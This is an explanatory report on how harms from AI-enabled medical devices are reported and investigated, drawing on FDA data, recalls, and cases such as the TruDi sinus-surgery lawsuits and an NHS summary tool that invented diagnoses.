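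Researchers usually start from a list of AI devices and look for matching reports, so their totals depend on the list. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an early analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, counted at least 1,401 between 2021 and October 2025. The three counts overlap, so they cannot be added together.

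| Count | Reports | Outcomes | Software problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early analysis | 266 | 43 described harm, including two deaths | 25 involved algorithm errors |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 | 84 classed as injuries, two as deaths | Not counted |
| Reuters | At least 1,401 | Not counted | At least 115 |

Few of these reports concern a wrong AI output that a clinician had to judge. In the early analysis, 184 of the 266 reports involved one model of mammography machine, and many of them described mechanical faults such as parts that moved on their own. In 23 of the 43 reports of harm, the patient received extra X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a scan.

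Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a home glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues collected. They also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in their table contain only 82%. In both reports classed as deaths, the spouse of a glucose monitor user had told the company that the user had died. There was no sign in either case that the monitor had contributed.

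In the early analysis, 18 reports (7%) involved a problem with how someone used the device, and ten of those described harm. Of the 248 reports about problems with the device itself, 33 described harm. Reports of use problems were therefore about four times as likely to describe harm. This difference may partly reflect what gets reported rather than how dangerous each kind of problem is, because manufacturers have to report a serious malfunction even if nobody is hurt, whereas a user's harmless mistake may never come to their attention.

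*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjustment for other factors, usage problems were associated with about 3.3 times the risk of recall, though the uncertainty range ran from no increase to almost 11 times.

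For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found neither a report in the FDA's database nor a safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. Some reports may have used a different product name. Even so, a hospital that checked these sources before buying a device could have found no reports or notices for half of the devices that manufacturers recalled.

### What patient-safety organisations have found

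Hospital reports could fill some of these gaps because staff see how an AI system fits into their work. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) examined the reports that Pennsylvania healthcare facilities send to a state database. Very few described AI as a cause or contributing factor, but the true number could be higher because staff do not always mention AI or name the software. For example, a nurse who reports a drug reaction may not know that an AI system drafted the prescription.

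The US patient-safety organisation ECRI surveyed 124 leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. According to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, nearly a third had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. About 11 people (9%) reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey counted people who knew of an error, so it does not measure how often errors occur. A respondent who knew of none might work in a hospital with a very accurate AI system or in one where nobody checks the system's output. ECRI has since opened its reporting network to AI errors and near misses.

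The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), England's national patient safety investigator, is examining AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported the start of the inquiry in August. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, there are signs that reporting routes for AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027, so for now most accounts of individual AI incidents come from companies, journalists and lawsuits rather than official investigations.

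### When no clinician sees the output

Some AI systems give their output straight to the patient. One report in the FDA's database came from a person who took a reading with a home heart monitor during a heart attack. The monitor displayed "normal sinus rhythm", and the user delayed seeking emergency care. One of the main arteries to the heart was completely blocked, and the user believed the delay had probably caused further damage.

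The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and the manufacturer pointed out that its labelling said so. The reading may have been correct, because the heart can keep a normal rhythm during a heart attack. A clinician who checked only the rhythm might therefore have approved it. The user needed escalation based on symptoms, such as a question about chest pain before the result appeared and an instruction to call an ambulance if the answer was yes.

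Four other users received a normal reading during a heart attack. Two did not delay seeking care, and it is unclear whether the other two did.

General-purpose chatbots create a similar problem over a much wider range of symptoms. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks them first among hazards for 2026 and notes that they are not regulated as medical devices. When Legion's prescribing AI in Utah escalates a suicidal patient's case, the company has physicians to take it. A general-purpose chatbot can advise a user to call a doctor or an emergency line, but it usually has no clinician to take over the conversation. If the user ignores the advice, or the chatbot fails to recognise the emergency, nobody else may know that anything is wrong.

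Manufacturers' duty to report to the FDA applies to medical devices, so these failures can easily stay out of its database. They may become known only if a user, a relative or a clinician connects the harm to a conversation and makes it public.

### When the reviewer does not see the error

In radiotherapy departments, the approval gate is a person who reviews and approves the treatment plan before the machine delivers it. Another report in the early analysis describes a failure of this gate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A member of staff was apparently preparing a plan at home on a laptop with a small screen. A click on the wrong function moved the target area. The reviewer approved the plan without noticing, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. The report mentions no lasting effects.

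The planning software used machine learning, but a person introduced this error. The approval gate failed as it might with a wrong AI output, because a plan with a slightly misplaced target still looks reasonable. Software that highlighted every change since the previous version would have given the reviewer something specific to check.

The most serious recent allegations concern surgery, where there is no time for a separate approval step. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to the system to identify anatomical structures and calculate a path between two points the surgeon chooses. The surgeon still makes every movement and can disregard the display.

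In June 2022, Erin Ralph had surgery in Texas to widen a sinus opening. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi misled the surgeon about where the instruments were and that a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, was injured. After she left hospital, it became clear that she had suffered a stroke, and surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A second patient, Donna Fernihough, alleges a similar injury and stroke in May 2023.

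If the allegations are true, the surgeon's constant attention was not enough, because the display was the surgeon's main evidence of where the instruments were. To reject a wrong output, a reviewer needs another source of information, such as an unusual feel in the tissue or a second measurement of position.

No court has found that the AI caused either injury. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any alleged injury. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device. Any navigation error could also have come from a part of the system that does not use AI, such as instrument tracking.

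### When the reviewer sees the error but saves it

A healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) traced the mistake to a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps doctors' practices process incoming documents.

The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The AI's summary left out the tonsillitis and described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes and medicines with doses. It listed the hospital as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

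Anima's tool had an approval gate. According to Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke for the health service, a person has to review every document before the practice files it. The reviewer noticed the mistake and began to correct the summary, but got distracted and saved the original. The false diagnosis entered the man's record, and presumably led to the screening invitation. The next day, a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and she and the man found the AI's summary in his notes.

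The man was only briefly worried, but a false record of heart disease and medicines could have misled a doctor treating him in an emergency. The health worker who spoke to Nolan pointed out that many older or less literate patients might not have realised anything was wrong.

In an experiment, this reviewer would have counted as catching the error, but the correction never reached the record. Software could make that failure less likely by locking the AI's version as soon as the reviewer starts editing, so that only a corrected version can enter the record. Because the hospital's name and address were invented, a hard stop with a simple rule that compared them with the original document would have blocked the summary even earlier.

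The approval gate also affected how strictly the tool was regulated. Annie was registered as a Class I device, the UK's lowest-risk category, and Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of AI tools in this class before anyone acts on it. As with the FDA's exemption for decision support, the lighter regulation depended on human review, which failed in this case.

### When no alarm arrives

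A warning system can fail because it has no rule for the error or because the warning never reaches anyone. HSSIB found an example of a missing rule in an electronic prescribing system that did not use AI. According to Clinical Services Journal's *Review highlights ongoing risk of harm linked to electronic patient record systems*, someone entered a prescription for a four-year-old girl's blood-thinning medicine incorrectly, and the system did not identify the error. She received five wrong doses, which contributed to bleeding around her brain.

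If the doses were too high for a child of her size, a hard limit like those in infusion pumps could have blocked the first one. Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS* summarises a later, May 2026 HSSIB report, which found that national checks on whether electronic prescribing systems comply with digital safety standards are inadequate. A hospital therefore can't assume that a widely used system has such limits.

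Babic and colleagues describe two reports in which the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' vital signs remotely, failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. No patient came to serious harm. The database contains only these two reports about the platform, both labelled as malfunctions, so the number of reports alone doesn't show how dangerous the fault could be. Regular test alerts that a nurse has to acknowledge would reveal such a fault before an emergency.

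There are no published accounts of automatic suspensions of clinical AI, so there is no known case in which a circuit breaker tripped and the fallback then harmed a patient. The nearest examples involve older devices such as the Therac-25. In its hazard list for 2026, ECRI also warns that hospitals plan too little for system outages in general.

### Errors that somebody caught

Only 11 of the 266 reports (4%) in the early analysis described near misses, in which someone intercepted a problem that would otherwise have caused harm. In some, users noticed that the software had calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation and stopped it before it reached the patient. These cases show that review can prevent serious harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because a clinician who corrects a wrong dose in a few seconds has little reason to file a report.

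Researchers can count these corrections by examining every case. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe research in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics where clinicians received recommendations from a language model. Reviewers examined 1,469 encounters and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians left 48 of these recommendations (about 42%) out of the final notes and included the other 67. Some clinicians may have ignored a recommendation without recognising that it was harmful, which would make the true catch rate lower.

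The reviewers also found 118 encounters in which an existing risk to the patient was fully mitigated. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the AI. An incident database would have recorded at most the harmful recommendations, and probably very few of those, since nobody had to report them.

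### Why more reports do not always mean more harm

TruDi shows how hard it is to interpret a rise in reports. In its roughly three years on the market without AI, the FDA received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. In roughly four years with AI, the FDA received at least 100, about nine times as many per year, and they described injuries to at least ten patients. The database doesn't record how many operations used TruDi, so the increase could reflect greater use rather than more problems per operation. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about the same incident, and publicity can prompt people to report events they would otherwise ignore.

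Reports cannot measure an approval gate's catch rate either. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 wrong AI drafts a year. In the first, physicians catch 900, and staff report ten of the 100 missed errors. In the second, physicians catch 100, and staff report ten of the 900 missed errors. All 20 reports describe errors that physicians missed, so someone reading them would conclude that the gates were equally useless, although one catches 90% of errors and the other 10%. The better hospital could look worse if it encouraged its staff to report more.

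Some faults cannot be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. No single patient's outcome can show that the prediction was wrong, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. The FDA's form covers one event at a time, so it cannot capture such a fault.

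Reports often lack basic details as well. None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Public records can also be years late. The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of harm from AI, added Ralph's operation in March 2026, almost four years after it took place and seven weeks after Reuters described it.

### The moral crumple zone

Reports also affect who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person held responsible for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

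The London case partly fits this description. Noble called it a "one-off case of human error", and the reviewer did save the wrong version. But the AI had invented the diagnoses, and the software allowed the uncorrected summary into the record. Another health worker told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. If the practice only reminds the reviewer to be more careful, the next distracted reviewer could make the same mistake.

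Manufacturers' explanations can shift blame in the same direction. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic concluded that its device had missed only one such event and that no patient was harmed. It told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents, and told Reuters that some involved the display of data, not the AI. If clinicians misread a confusing display, the event could reasonably count as either a use error or a design fault, and the company writing the report has an interest in calling it a use error.

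In other cases, human error may be the right explanation. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who received a negative result from HeartFlow, which assesses blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been wrong and urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. The company investigated and attributed the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues argue that independent investigators should examine serious injuries and deaths before a report is filed, since regulators otherwise have to take the reporter's explanation at face value.

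WireByte's *UK report warns AI medical errors could lead to doctor lawsuits* describes a warning from the Medical Protection Society that clinicians could become a "liability sink", held legally responsible for mistakes made by AI. The society defends doctors accused of malpractice, so it has an interest in where liability falls. But if reviewers expect to be blamed for every error they approve, they also have less reason to report the errors that harmed nobody, which are the reports hospitals most lack.

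Lawsuits can counter this by making companies disclose what they knew. In September 2026, a Texas appeals court refused Acclarent's petition over the disclosure of redacted parts of documents in a TruDi case, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة*. The ruling did not address what caused the patient's injury. Fernihough's lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Internal documents could help establish whether that is true, which an account of what the surgeon did in the operating room could not.
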